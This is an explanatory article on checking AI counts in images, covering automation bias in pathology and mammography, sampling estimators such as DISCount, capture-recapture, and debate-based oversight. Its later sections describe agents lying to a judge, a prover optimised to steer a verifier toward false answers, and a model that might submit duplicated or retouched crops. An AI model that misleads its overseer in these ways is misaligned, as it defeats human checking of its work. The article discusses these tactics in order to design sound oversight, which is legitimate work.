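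In both studies, omissions fell more than phantoms. In the dog study, omissions fell by 38% and phantoms by only about 4%, and 14 of the 23 pathologists marked more phantoms with the boxes than without. This does not necessarily contradict the hypothesis, because the omission totals combine cells that the software marked with cells that it missed. The boxes reduce omissions by showing pathologists cells they would have overlooked, but they could still make pathologists less likely to find the cells that the software missed.

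We can't tell from the published totals how many of the mitotic figures a pathologist left out were ones the software had also missed, and how many were ones it had correctly boxed. In the dog study, the software alone missed 496 of 2,617 mitotic figures. With its boxes on the screen, the average pathologist missed about 620. A pathologist could reach that total by finding none of the 496 and leaving out about 124 correctly boxed cells, or by finding 100 of the 496 and leaving out about 224 correctly boxed cells.

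The average pathologist therefore rejected at least 124 correct marks. They also added at least 54 phantoms of their own, since they marked about 460 phantoms and the software marked 406. Only two of the 23 pathologists had a higher F1 than the software.

The software also drew lighter boxes around candidates it had classified as look-alikes, so that pathologists could overrule it. These boxes give an overseer a short list of places to look first for missed cells. But a cell the software never picked out as a candidate had no box of either colour.

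Bertram and colleagues suggest showing all the marked cells side by side in a separate window to speed up review. This would work well for finding phantoms, but the pathologist would still have to search the original image for missed cells.

#### Old thresholds

Better counts can also make old thresholds misleading. The average count in the dog study rose from 33 in the first round to 52 in the second and 60 in the third. One published scheme puts tumours with no mitotic figures in the group with the best prognosis, but the pathologists reported a count of zero 63 times in the first round and only three times in the third. Thresholds based on unaided counts already reflect the cells that people usually miss, so Bertram and colleagues call for new ones.

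### Agreement between readers

The software's marks made pathologists agree more. In the dog study, their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.70 when they chose their own areas, 0.81 when they all counted in the same area, and 0.92 when they also had the boxes.

A more recent study shows how much of this can come from the choice of area. Simmat, Guichard and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology*, had two junior pathologists score 50 breast tumours with and without software, and compared their scores with the consensus of three experts. With the software, one pathologist's accuracy rose from 62% to 76% and the other's from 64% to 78%. Agreement between their scores rose from 0.59 to 0.88.

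In an earlier test, this software found only 44% of the mitotic figures, and 72% of its marks were wrong. It could still help because it led both pathologists to areas with many dividing cells. The areas they chose overlapped on 60% of the slides with the software and 44% without it. Simmat and colleagues scored whole slides, so their results don't show how the pathologists handled individual marks.

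*AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* (2026) covers a related task, scoring a stain for a protein called Ki67. With AI, agreement rose from 0.74 to 1.00 among pathologists and from 0.78 to 0.99 among medical students. The rise alone doesn't show that the scores became more accurate, because readers who all copied the software's number would also agree perfectly, even if the number was wrong.

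### Planted errors

To separate the two errors, researchers need to know exactly which marks are wrong and which mitotic figures have no mark. For *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) planted errors in images of dog tumours with known mitotic figures. They removed 149 correct marks (a fifth of the total) and added 149 false ones.

Ten experts first marked the images from scratch. Two weeks later they corrected the prepared marks. They knew that the marks were computer-generated but not that some were deliberately wrong.

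| Planted error | What the table shows | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark removed, cell hard to spot | Experts marked the cell | 26% | 18% |
| Mark removed, medium | Experts marked the cell | 43% | 26% |
| Mark removed, cell easy to spot | Experts marked the cell | 66% | 41% |
| False mark, easy to recognise | Experts accepted the phantom | 14% | 71% |
| False mark, medium | Experts accepted the phantom | 17% | 77% |
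| False mark, hard to recognise | Experts accepted the phantom | 26% | 84% |

The first three rows support the hypothesis about omissions. On average, the experts found about 45% of these cells when they worked from scratch, but only about 28% when the other cells already had marks.

The last three rows contradict the hypothesis about phantoms. The experts wrongly counted about 19% of these look-alikes without marks, but accepted about 77% with marks. Looking at the marked spot is enough to check a mark only if the overseer can tell what is there. Even experts often can't tell with mitotic figures, so a mark may influence their decision.

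The way the experts corrected the marks may also have mattered. The false marks were already on the image, so an expert who did nothing accepted them. In the study by Bertram and colleagues, pathologists had to click on every cell they wanted to count, even if it had a box, which may be one reason phantoms hardly changed there.

Despite the planted errors, the experts' agreement with the reference rose from 0.43 to 0.70, and their average time per image fell from 338 to 111 seconds. Most of the marks were correct, so relying on them helped on average. Suppose an image has 100 mitotic figures and the software marks 80 of them. At the rates in this experiment, an expert would find nine of the other 20 without the software and about six with it. If the marks also lead the expert to ten of the 80 that they would have overlooked, the expert misses about seven fewer cells in total.

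Marzahl and colleagues repeated the experiment with cells from horses' lungs. In a difficult task, grading cells for signs of bleeding, the experts restored only 10% of the removed cells when they checked existing marks, compared with 28% when they worked from scratch. The correction rates for ten planted phantoms and duplicates were closer, at 54% and 60%. The marks therefore hindered the search for missing cells more than the correction of other errors in this task, as the hypothesis predicts. In an easier task, sorting clearly different cell types, correction rates fell by only six to eight percentage points for every kind of error.

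### Keeping a correct answer when the software is wrong

In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how often software marks led people to abandon a correct decision. They asked 32 medical professionals, from students to specialists, to find mitotic figures in 48 images of meningiomas, a type of brain tumour. The participants worked alone first, then with the software after a three-month break. The reference set of 88 mitotic figures again drew on an antibody test.

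When participants had been right and the software was wrong, they kept their answer 74% of the time on average. When they had been wrong and the software was right, they switched 78% of the time. The 74% covers both the software's false marks and the cells it missed, so it doesn't show which kind of error was harder to resist.

The participants could open a card that explained each mark with a heat map and similar cells. They opened it for only 15% of the marks, and 14 of the 29 people who used the software never opened one. Eight of the 29 kept the marks hidden most of the time and switched them on briefly for each image. This lets a person search the image before the marks can influence the search.

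Gu and colleagues also combined three people's answers, keeping only the cells that at least two had marked. Precision rose from 0.82 for one person with software to 0.90, while recall rose only from 0.82 to 0.84. Voting removes false marks made by only one person, but it also removes real cells that only one person found. An overseer more worried about missed cells could instead recheck every cell that anyone marked.

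### Where people look when an image has marks

Radiologists who read mammograms look for cancers instead of counting cells, but they face the same two errors. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme on 60 cases, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cancer-free cases in which it had marked something.

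For the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. For the false marks, their median specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. These results fit both halves of the hypothesis.

But the gain on false marks may have come from the scores beside them. The AI rated each suspicious area from 0 to 100 and marked those rated 10 or higher. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two rated 35 and one rated 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, which a plain box or point could not do.

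Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on slightly fewer places per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). This change was small compared with the large drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center found a clearer shift of attention in their eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), which used mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that with AI, the radiologists spent more time looking at the marked areas and less at the rest of the breast. They were also more accurate overall. This shift can help radiologists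 find cancer when the marks are right, but it can also make them more likely to miss a cancer outside the marks.

### Marks for ordinary users

SketchVLM, a system by Collins and colleagues, has general vision-language models draw numbered markers on objects. It puts the marks on a separate layer, so the user can compare them with the unaltered picture. Collins and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers and the quality of the drawings, but not whether people who see the drawings catch more wrong answers. They warn that users may trust incorrect drawings too much.

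Asking a model to mark each object can also change its count. In tests of open models, drawing markers raised Kimi K3's counting accuracy from 86% to 94% but lowered Qwen3.5-397B's from 74% to 58%.

In another of their tests, GPT-5 had to predict which of three buckets a falling ball would land in and draw the ball's path. A second model, shown only the drawing, could work out GPT-5's answer 99% of the time, but GPT-5 was right only 70% of the time. So in at least 29% of cases, the drawing matched a wrong answer. A user has to compare the path with the ledges in the picture to notice the mistake.

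## DISCount: estimating a large count from a sample of checks

A pathologist can check every marked cell in a few microscope fields, but nobody can check every object in hundreds of thousands of images, so people overseeing a very large count have to check a sample and estimate the rest. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023) showed in *DISCount* how to do this using a detector too unreliable to trust on its own. People count the objects in some of the images, and a formula turns their counts into an estimated total with an error range. Members of the same group have since improved the method while keeping the same basic idea.

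### Correcting the detector's total

The detector first counts the objects in every image. The program then picks images at random, in proportion to those counts, so an image where the detector found 50 objects is ten times as likely to come up as one where it found five. A person counts the objects in each chosen image, and the estimate is

estimated total = detector's total × average of (person's count / detector's count)

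Suppose a photograph of sheep has four tiles, and the detector finds 100 sheep in all. The true total is 101.

| Tile | Detector's count | True count | Chance of selection | True count / detector's count | Estimate from this tile alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 50% | 0.8 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 36 | 30% | 1.2 | 120 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15% | 1.0 | 100 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 5% | 2.0 | 200 |

An estimate from one tile can be far off. But the average of the possible estimates, weighted by each tile's chance of selection, is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 120 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.05 × 200 = 101. This is the true total, so the estimate is unbiased. For this to work, the detector has to be consistent but not necessarily accurate. If it always found exactly half the sheep, a single tile would give the right total.

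The program would never sample a tile where the detector found nothing, so the estimate would miss any sheep in it. Perez and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small amount to each of the detector's counts. If a tile has two sheep and a detector count of zero, the program might treat the zero as 0.1. It will seldom sample that tile, but when it does, the tile's ratio is 2/0.1 = 20.

### Birds on radar and buildings after a tsunami

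Some birds sleep in large flocks, and weather radar picks them up when they leave in the morning. The best detectors for these flocks had an average precision of only about 50%. In an earlier project around the Great Lakes, people spent 184 hours screening nearly 64,000 detections from a dozen radar stations. Screening detections from the whole US network would take at least ten times as long.

Perez and colleagues tested DISCount on these radar data and on 113 satellite images of Palu, Indonesia, in which they counted the buildings damaged in the 2018 tsunami. The detectors' own totals were off by about 149% for the birds and 136% for the buildings. To bring the average error down to 20%, DISCount needed about a third as many checked samples as picking images with equal probability did.

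The paper's headline figure is larger, a 9- to 12-fold saving in labour. It includes time saved per object, because people in an earlier study took 9 seconds to check an existing box and another 25.5 seconds to draw one. But the formula requires the true number of objects in each chosen image, including those without a box, and the 9 seconds don't include time to search for them. The threefold saving is the safer figure because it doesn't assume that 9 seconds per object is enough.

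One sample can also be used to estimate several counts. Relief planners may want a count for each town as well as for the whole region. Choosing 70 images from the whole area gave better estimates for seven overlapping regions than choosing ten images separately for each region.

The error ranges were too narrow. A 95% range should contain the true total 95% of the time, but for the bird counts even the best version's ranges contained it only about 80% of the time. A few images, like tile D, can have much higher ratios than the rest. If the sample includes none of them, the estimate is too low, and the range is narrow because the sampled ratios are so similar. The images with the highest ratios are those where the detector missed most of the objects, so an overseer should be especially wary of a narrow range when omissions are the main concern.

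### Newer versions

Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measurement*, made two changes. The images that people count also serve to retrain the detector, and no image comes up twice. After each new tile, the program computes

estimate = objects counted so far + person's count in the new tile / chance of selecting that tile

If people have counted 2,000 birds so far, and the next tile holds 20 and had a 0.2% chance of selection, the estimated total is 2,000 + 20/0.002 = 12,000. The program averages these estimates over all rounds and gives more weight to later ones, when the detector is better and fewer tiles remain.

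One test used a photograph of tree swallows over reeds in Connecticut. The team cut it into 1,426 tiles and counted every bird by hand, 12,486 in all. After people had counted 50 tiles, the estimate was 11,977 ± 1,076, about 4% too low. A detector trained on 50 randomly chosen tiles was off by 33% on average when counting alone.

For the radar birds, retraining did little to improve the detector's own totals. The typical error fell from 378% to 168% after people had checked ten days of data, then rose to 279% after forty. The sampling estimate was off by 23% after forty days and by 6% after 200, about a quarter of the days in the data. In most experiments, as the sample grew, the error ranges came to contain the true count about as often as intended.

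*Scalable Model-Assisted Multi-Target Estimation in Large Image Collections*, by Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, compared methods on five datasets with 7 to 80 kinds of object. With very few checked images, or many kinds of object to count at once, picking images with equal probability and using the sample to correct the model's total worked better than choosing images by the detector's counts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a general form of this approach, in which a model makes predictions for everything and a small set of trusted labels corrects them.

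### Checks in wildlife surveys

Wildlife researchers now often use software to count animals and then have people correct the count. Bennitt, Costelloe and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Local Ecological Knowledge*, counted a herd of buffalo in a 23-minute drone video from Botswana. The software tracked 2,972 animals across a line on the screen and put a coloured dot on each. Three reviewers watched the video in short clips and looked for missed buffalo, double counts and dots on things that weren't buffalo.

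They found no double counts, one zebra counted as a buffalo, and about 700 missed buffalo. The corrected total was 3,676. An overseer who had checked only the dots would have removed the zebra and reported 2,971, about 19% too few. There were no double counts because the team had already thrown out every track that didn't cross the whole line, which left 2,972 of the original 4,868 tracks.

Bennitt and colleagues used sampling to check the reviewers. All three reviewers had agreed on 61 of the 95 clips. One of them went through the other 34 again, and a fourth person independently reviewed eight of those, chosen at random. The fourth person found no buffalo that the reviewer had missed, though the reviewer had counted one animal twice. Because the sample was so small, the reviewer could still have missed up to 9% of the undotted animals, which would raise the total to 3,743.

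In Tsavo National Park in Kenya, a camera system on an aircraft took about 165,000 images. According to *Comparing an automated high definition oblique camera system to rearseat observers*, people read a random sample of 11,553 images a second time to estimate the chance of detecting each species, then used the estimates to calculate correction factors. Checking every image is far more work. In *Confidence Thresholds*, a camera-trap study of kangaroos and their relatives, three people spent about two weeks labelling every detection in 118,663 images as true, false or duplicate and adding the animals the software missed.

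### An audit of one image

The same reasoning applies to a single picture. Suppose a model puts 1,000 marks on an aerial photograph of a large flock of sheep. The overseer takes two random samples, one of the marks and one of areas of the photograph.

| Sample | What the overseer finds | Estimate for the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of the 1,000 marks | 94 on-target, 4 phantoms, 2 duplicates | 940 sheep with a mark |
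| 40 of 400 equal tiles | 12 sheep without a mark | 120 sheep without a mark |

The estimated total is 940 + 120 = 1,060. If the overseer had checked only the marks, the answer would have been 940, and it would have supported only an "at least" claim. An answer of 940 is 120 below the estimate, further than the model's uncorrected count, which was 60 below.

The overseer can avoid counting a sheep on a border twice by assigning each sheep to the tile that contains its head. The crops should then extend a little beyond the tile so that the whole animal is visible.

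#### The error range

For the marks, the usual formula for a percentage gives a 95% range of

1.96 × 1,000 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 100) ≈ 46.5

or about 47 sheep either way. For the tiles, each sheep found stands for ten in the whole picture. If the missed sheep are scattered independently, the range is

1.96 × 10 × √12 ≈ 67.9

or about 68 either way. Independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the range for the total is

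√(46.5² + 67.9²) ≈ 82

The flock therefore has roughly 978 to 1,142 sheep. The model's original count of 1,000 lies inside this range, so the audit doesn't prove that the model was wrong, but 940 lies outside it.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the tiles. Searching 40 more tiles would narrow the combined range from 82 to about 67, while checking 40 more marks would narrow it only to about 78. But searching a tile takes longer than checking a mark, so the better choice depends on how long each takes.

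The overseer could also do both checks in the same crops. With 1,000 marks in 400 tiles, 40 tiles contain about 100 marks. But marks in the same tile are often right or wrong together, so the overseer learns less from six marks in one tile than from six spread across the field. For example, a tile that shows a heap of pale stones may hold six phantom marks.

Clustering widens the range for missed sheep even more. Suppose the overseer finds all 12 unmarked sheep in two of the 40 tiles, six in each. The estimate is still 120, but a formula based on the variation between tiles gives a range of about 164 either way. The lower end is below zero, which is impossible and shows that 40 tiles are too few for such a flock. If the overseer expects the model to miss sheep mainly under trees, it helps to sample wooded and open tiles separately and add the two estimates.

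These ranges cover only the error that comes from checking a random sample of tiles. They assume that the overseer sees every unmarked sheep in those tiles and judges every mark correctly. In *Deep in the Jungle* (2026), a study of chimpanzees in camera-trap footage from dense forest, the detector missed about 37% of the animals that a human annotator could find. The error ranges still looked stable when the researchers resampled their data, because resampling doesn't add animals that the detector never found.

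A sample of tiles also gives no information about the land outside the images. *AI-based satellite survey offers independent assessment of migratory wildebeest numbers* reported a count from satellite images covering more than 4,000 square kilometres in each of two years. According to a correction published in December 2025, the count covers only the animals visible in that area and the herd extended beyond it, so the figure should not be treated as the size of the whole population.

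### Why a sample of marks misses duplicates

The overseer in this audit recognised two duplicates only because the crops showed the neighbouring marks. If each crop had shown a single mark, both duplicates would have looked right, and the estimate would have been 1,080.

The sample itself will seldom reveal the problem by containing both marks of a pair. The first mark has a 100 in 1,000 chance of selection. If it is in the sample, 99 places remain for the other 999 marks:

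100/1,000 × 99/999 ≈ 0.0099

So the chance is about 1%. Even if 20 sheep have two marks each, the sample has only about an 18% chance of containing both marks for at least one of them. The overseer would need to sample about 707 of the 1,000 marks to have an even chance of including both marks for a particular sheep.

Showing the neighbouring marks solves this but makes it easy to subtract too much. If 20 sheep have two marks each, a sample of 100 should contain about four of those 40 marks. If the overseer rejects all four, the estimate is 40 duplicates, although only 20 marks are surplus. One way to avoid this is to accept the lower-numbered mark of each pair and reject the higher-numbered one.

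A better method is to have a program list every pair of marks less than a sheep's length apart. The overseer looks at each pair in one crop and removes the real duplicates. Sampling is then needed only for phantoms and omissions.

### When the sample contains no errors

If the overseer checks 100 marks and all are right, the best estimate of the error rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. Let *p* be the share of bad marks. In a large set of marks, the chance of finding none in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

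*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is called the rule of three. After 100 checks without an error, the overseer can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the marks, or 30 in 1,000, are bad. To lower the limit to 1%, the overseer needs 300 checks without an error.

The rule is weaker for omissions. If the overseer searches 40 of the 400 tiles and finds no unmarked sheep, up to 3/40 = 7.5% of the tiles, or 30, could still contain some, and the rule doesn't limit how many unmarked sheep each of them holds. The search can also easily miss a small number of omissions. If the model has overlooked five sheep in five different tiles, a search of 40 tiles will find none of them 59% of the time.

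### Estimating what two counters both missed

Another way to estimate omissions is to have two people or models mark the same picture independently. Suppose counter A has 900 valid marks, counter B has 850, and 800 sheep have a mark from both. The simplest formula, which *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) calls the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is

estimated total = A's marks × B's marks / marks in common = 900 × 850 / 800 ≈ 956

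Of the 850 sheep that B found, A also found 800, or 94%. If A found 94% of all the sheep, then A's 900 are 94% of about 956. The two counters marked 950 different sheep between them, so the estimate implies that there are about six sheep neither of them found.

This only works with marks, because the totals 900 and 850 alone don't show how many sheep both counters found. The overseer also has to remove false marks first. If each counter had another 20 false marks, all in different places, their totals would rise but the overlap wouldn't, and the formula would give 920 × 870 / 800 ≈ 1,000.

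#### Two observers in one aircraft

Researchers use this method to count large animals from the air. In Schlossberg, Chase and Griffin's *Testing the Accuracy of Aerial Surveys for Large Mammals* (2016), two observers sat one behind the other on each side of a plane over Botswana and counted elephants in the same strip of land. A cloth between them and separate intercoms kept each from reacting to the other's sightings. The team later matched their sightings, mostly from photographs.

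They recorded 308 herds. On average, an observer found an estimated 76% of the herds and 87% of the elephants. The share of elephants found is higher because large herds are easier to see. An observer had a 65% chance of spotting a lone elephant but almost never missed a herd of more than 25.

Such differences make the simple formula too low. Suppose a field holds 500 adult sheep and 500 lambs, and each counter independently finds 98% of the adults but only 50% of the lambs. Each counter then finds 740 animals, with about 605 in common:

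740 × 740 / 605 ≈ 905

The estimate is almost 10% below the true 1,000. The large overlap among the adults makes both counters look better at finding lambs than they are. Applying the formula separately to adults and lambs gives the correct 500 for each. But if another 100 lambs lie where neither counter can see them, the marks and the estimate stay the same.

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) works out the method for two people searching for research papers and warns against assuming that everything is equally easy to find. Aerial survey teams therefore record things that affect visibility, such as group size, distance and vegetation, and include them in their calculations.

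Lubow and Ransom (2016), in *Practical Bias Correction in Aerial Surveys of Large Mammals*, tested this on herds of wild horses whose true size other researchers already knew. In six surveys, the estimates were between about 9% too low and 14% too high, and every 95% range contained the true number. Some of the ranges were very wide. In the hardest area, where the observers missed about half the horses, the true number was 301 and the estimate was 342, with a range of 232 to 521.

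In one pair of helicopter surveys, the estimated number of horses fell by 509, with a range of 497 to 527, but managers had removed only 467 between the two flights. Lubow and Ransom think that many horses ran from the helicopter and raised dust that both observers could see, while others ran into areas the crew had already covered. The observers agreed on almost everything they saw, so the calculation treated them as nearly perfect. In an earlier study, where some horses were much easier to see than others, using only two sightings would have made the estimate up to 22.7% too low.

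The error is smaller when the observers have different blind spots. In *Effects of distance on detectability of Arctic waterfowl*, the helicopter's floats blocked the rear observer's view of nearby birds, and that observer found more of the distant ones instead. The estimates were almost the same whether or not the calculation included distance.

Even with the same sightings, the estimated number that both observers missed can depend heavily on the statistical model. For the elephants, the estimate was about 22 herds with one model and nine with another. Schlossberg and colleagues explain that the first model assumes the missed herds resemble the herds that someone saw, although missed herds are probably smaller.

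Two copies of the same model would be a poor pair of counters for a count by pointing, because they would probably overlook the same lambs. A person and a model are more likely to miss different animals, provided the person marks the picture before seeing the model's marks. In the experiment with planted errors, experts found fewer of the unmarked cells when the other cells already had marks.

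## Debate over a hidden image: an overseer who sees only small pieces

An overseer who can look at only a few crops could have a second model search the image, then check only the places that model disputes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a general form of this method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two systems argue against each other, and a judge decides which one is right. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested this claim in one small experiment with images.

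### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole picture, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed:

1. One agent named the true digit and the other named a false one.
2. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had four or six.
3. The judge, a small image classifier, chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better.

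The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them. Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the true digit won.

| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar free to change its digit | Debate, liar held to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

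The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% comes partly from giving the judge fewer options. Without a debate, the judge chose among ten digits, but once both agents had named a digit, it compared only those two. When the liar was free to change its digit, the judge still chose among all ten, so the gains of 11.5 and 15 points are a fairer measure of how much the agents' choice of pixels helped.

A rule like the one that makes the liar commit to one digit would matter for counts too. If a model has to submit all its points or boxes before anyone objects, it can't claim afterwards that it had marked a sheep it missed.

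The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The judge could recognise only digits, and the agents were played by a search program that tried thousands of continuations before each move and could compute exactly how the judge would react. The agents could reveal only inked pixels. An honest agent therefore couldn't prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and most of the successful lies were 8s and 9s. In a dispute over a count, the rival must be able to show empty places, such as bare grass where the model has marked an object that isn't there.

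Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. Lying proved very hard in informal games, but the researchers left formal tests to later work.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

The 2018 experiment compared the pixels the agents chose only with random ones. A later version, described in the LessWrong post *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, added a comparison with consultancy, in which a single agent chooses both the answer and all the evidence for it. The judge saw four of the 36 squares in each picture. The team used digits, clothes and small colour photographs, each in an original and an altered version.

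Some judges were trained only on random squares. With these judges, a lone agent named the true answer less often as it got better at choosing convincing squares. Its accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points on ordinary digits and 22.8 on altered ones. With an opponent, the change in accuracy ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.8-point gain. But averaging the judge's answers over random sets of four squares worked almost as well as the best debates, which were at most 2.9 points more accurate.

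Debate had no clear advantage when the team trained judges on the squares the agents actually chose. On ordinary digits, the best debate reached 94.1% and the lone agent 94.4%, if the judge also knew which answer the agent was defending.

An opponent may help the overseer more in counting objects than in recognizing a digit. A few random squares from an image of a digit often contain some of its strokes, but a few random crops will probably miss a single unmarked lamb that may appear in only one of 300.

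*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) describes a task closer to checking a mark. Each picture contained one small plus sign, red or blue. A network called the verifier had to name the colour but could process only part of the picture. Another network, the prover, chose where the verifier looked. The prover aimed for the answer "blue" even when the plus was red, and in that case it sent the verifier to the patch that looked most like a blue plus.

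A verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim when the researchers later optimised a prover to mislead it, while one trained against a misleading prover rejected nearly all of them. An overseer who has practised only on correct marks may be similarly easy to fool, so the practice crops should include pale stones that look like sheep.

### A rival for a list of marks

None of these experiments involved a count, so the following procedure is reasoning, not a reported result.

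One model gives a count and a mark for each object it counted. A rival model sees the picture and the marks, and wins if it can show one unmarked object or two marks on the same object. If the first model has marked 47 sheep, for example, the rival might claim there is an unmarked lamb 2,210 pixels from the left edge and 640 from the top. The overseer then looks at one crop around that place instead of searching 300 crops.

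Irving and colleagues write a debate with two moves as

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

This means that there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge *H* accepts the answer to question *q*. Here *x* is the list of marks, *y* is the place the rival names, and *H* is the overseer, who judges the crop. The claim that there are no more than 47 sheep covers every possible *y*, so the rival needs only one to refute it. If the rival finds nothing, only one search has failed to refute the list, and the result is only as reliable as the rival's ability to spot a missed sheep.

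#### How often the rival succeeds

Suppose the first model has missed five sheep, and the rival finds each of them independently with a probability of 0.2. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A rival that overlooks four sheep in five still has a 67% chance of exposing a list that omits five sheep. The chance rises to 89% if the list omits ten and falls to 20% if it omits only one.

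If the overseer thought beforehand that the list was equally likely to be complete or to be missing five sheep, a failed search raises the probability that it is complete from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33) ≈ 75%.

A rival that shares the model's blind spots is less useful. It might find each missed sheep with probability 0.4 in half the pictures and find none in the other half, where the lambs are the colour of the bracken. Its average is still 0.2 per sheep, but its chance of exposing a list with five omissions falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 46%. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *When does debate help a weak judge* raises this worry about critics from the same family of models. A rival from another developer is therefore probably better than a second copy of the same model.

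A rival can also search with different phrases. In *Visual Thinking* by Kielar and Chaudhari (2026), a vision-language model suggests new search phrases for SAM 3. When SAM 3 found nothing for "finger food" in one picture, it found every piece using "corn candy" and "triangular candy". On FSC-147, the complete system, which also used example boxes and tiles, reduced SAM 3's average count error from 33.5 to 14.8. Some new phrases were too broad. For example, "spiky fruit" added dragon fruit to a count of something else. In a challenge, such a mistake would only make the overseer check one image crop unnecessarily.

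Some developers train a model to challenge itself. In *Think, Look, and Revise*, Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for correct answers that contained the word "re-examine" and penalised it for using the word in a wrong answer. Along with other training, this raised its accuracy on a counting test from 68.7% to 75.8%, though its blind spots probably stayed the same.

#### False alarms and silence

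The rival's challenges need a limit, because it may search for the stone that looks most like a sheep, much as the prover searched for the most convincing patch. If the overseer misjudges 5% of such crops and allows 20 challenges, the chance of accepting at least one false challenge is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The overseer could instead allow three challenges, or deduct points for each one that fails.

Debate can also fail when the rival agrees with the count. One rule in the *Quantilized debate* experiment let the second agent defend the same answer as the first. The two often agreed, and then neither gained anything by revealing useful squares. For judges who didn't know the agents' answers, accuracy fell to about 58%, roughly the same as with random squares. If the rival has no objection, the overseer should therefore still require it to name the place where an unmarked sheep is most likely.

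#### Totals without marks

Sometimes a model leaves most of the objects unmarked, so a rival has little to dispute. On FSC-147, Kielar and Chaudhari found that Claude Opus 5.5 often counted the objects in a few patches and estimated the total from them. Its totals were off by 10.5 objects on average, while the number of boxes it gave was off by 30.1, so estimating was more accurate but left less to check.

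Irving and colleagues describe a way to challenge totals like these, using the number of primes below a limit as their example. Applied to a photograph, it works by halving:

1. The model says there are 1,000 sheep, with 560 in the left half and 440 in the right.
2. The rival says which half is wrong.
3. The model splits that half again, and the rival chooses again.
4. When a single tile is left, the overseer counts the sheep in it.

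With 400 tiles, this takes at most nine splits. The overseer checks that each pair of numbers adds up and looks at one crop. The method needs a rule that assigns each sheep on a border to a single tile, such as Jia and colleagues' instruction to count only objects whose centre lies inside the crop. It works only if the rival can tell which half's count is wrong, and that may be hard when both halves contain hundreds of sheep.

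### What coordinates alone reveal

Before asking for any crops, the overseer can have a program run the tests from the first section, which compare the stated count with the number of marks and flag marks that lie outside the image or almost in the same place. A mark outside the image may only mean that the model used the wrong coordinate scale, and two marks close together can both be right if the objects are very small or one stands behind the other.

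Evenly spaced points are another warning sign. The points (120, 340), (160, 340), (200, 340) and (240, 340) are 40 pixels apart, as they might be if the model had continued a pattern instead of locating each object. Cars in a car park can also be evenly spaced, so the overseer should ask for a crop before rejecting the points.

Training programs use similar checks. The check in *PointRL* (2026), a method for teaching models to point, also rejects an empty list. That would be a mistake when checking counts, because the right answer may be zero.

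Exact repeats are especially worth checking for in long lists, because an entry that repeats both the label and the coordinates of an earlier one is almost certainly an error. A repeated label alone can be correct, as when a list of 47 boxes repeats "sheep" 47 times. *Dense Coordinate-List Fine-Tuning Induces a Controllable Interference Surface in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the model therefore can't use a repeated label to decide when to stop.

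None of these checks can detect an omission. If someone deletes one point from a correct list of 48 well-spaced points and changes the stated count to 47, the shorter list passes every check that the full list passed, because the checks don't depend on what is in the field. They can also miss a point moved from a sheep to an empty patch of grass. They easily catch runaway coordinates like those in the CountAgent experiments, but not the omissions in the same experiments.

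### Who cuts and chooses the crops

A crop settles a dispute only if it shows what is really in the picture. Irving and colleagues make this a condition of debate, since arguing about a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden. In text experiments, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) let debaters quote from an article that the judge couldn't read, and a separate tool checked that each quote really appeared in the article.

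For a count, an ordinary program can cut each crop from the original file at the coordinates the model gives. A model that supplied its own crops could send the same sheep twice, shifted by a few pixels, or a sheep from another photograph. It could also send a retouched image, perhaps without intending to deceive, if it used an image generator to sharpen a blurred animal. The program should use the full-size original, because the model may have worked from a smaller copy in which a lamb is only a few pixels long.

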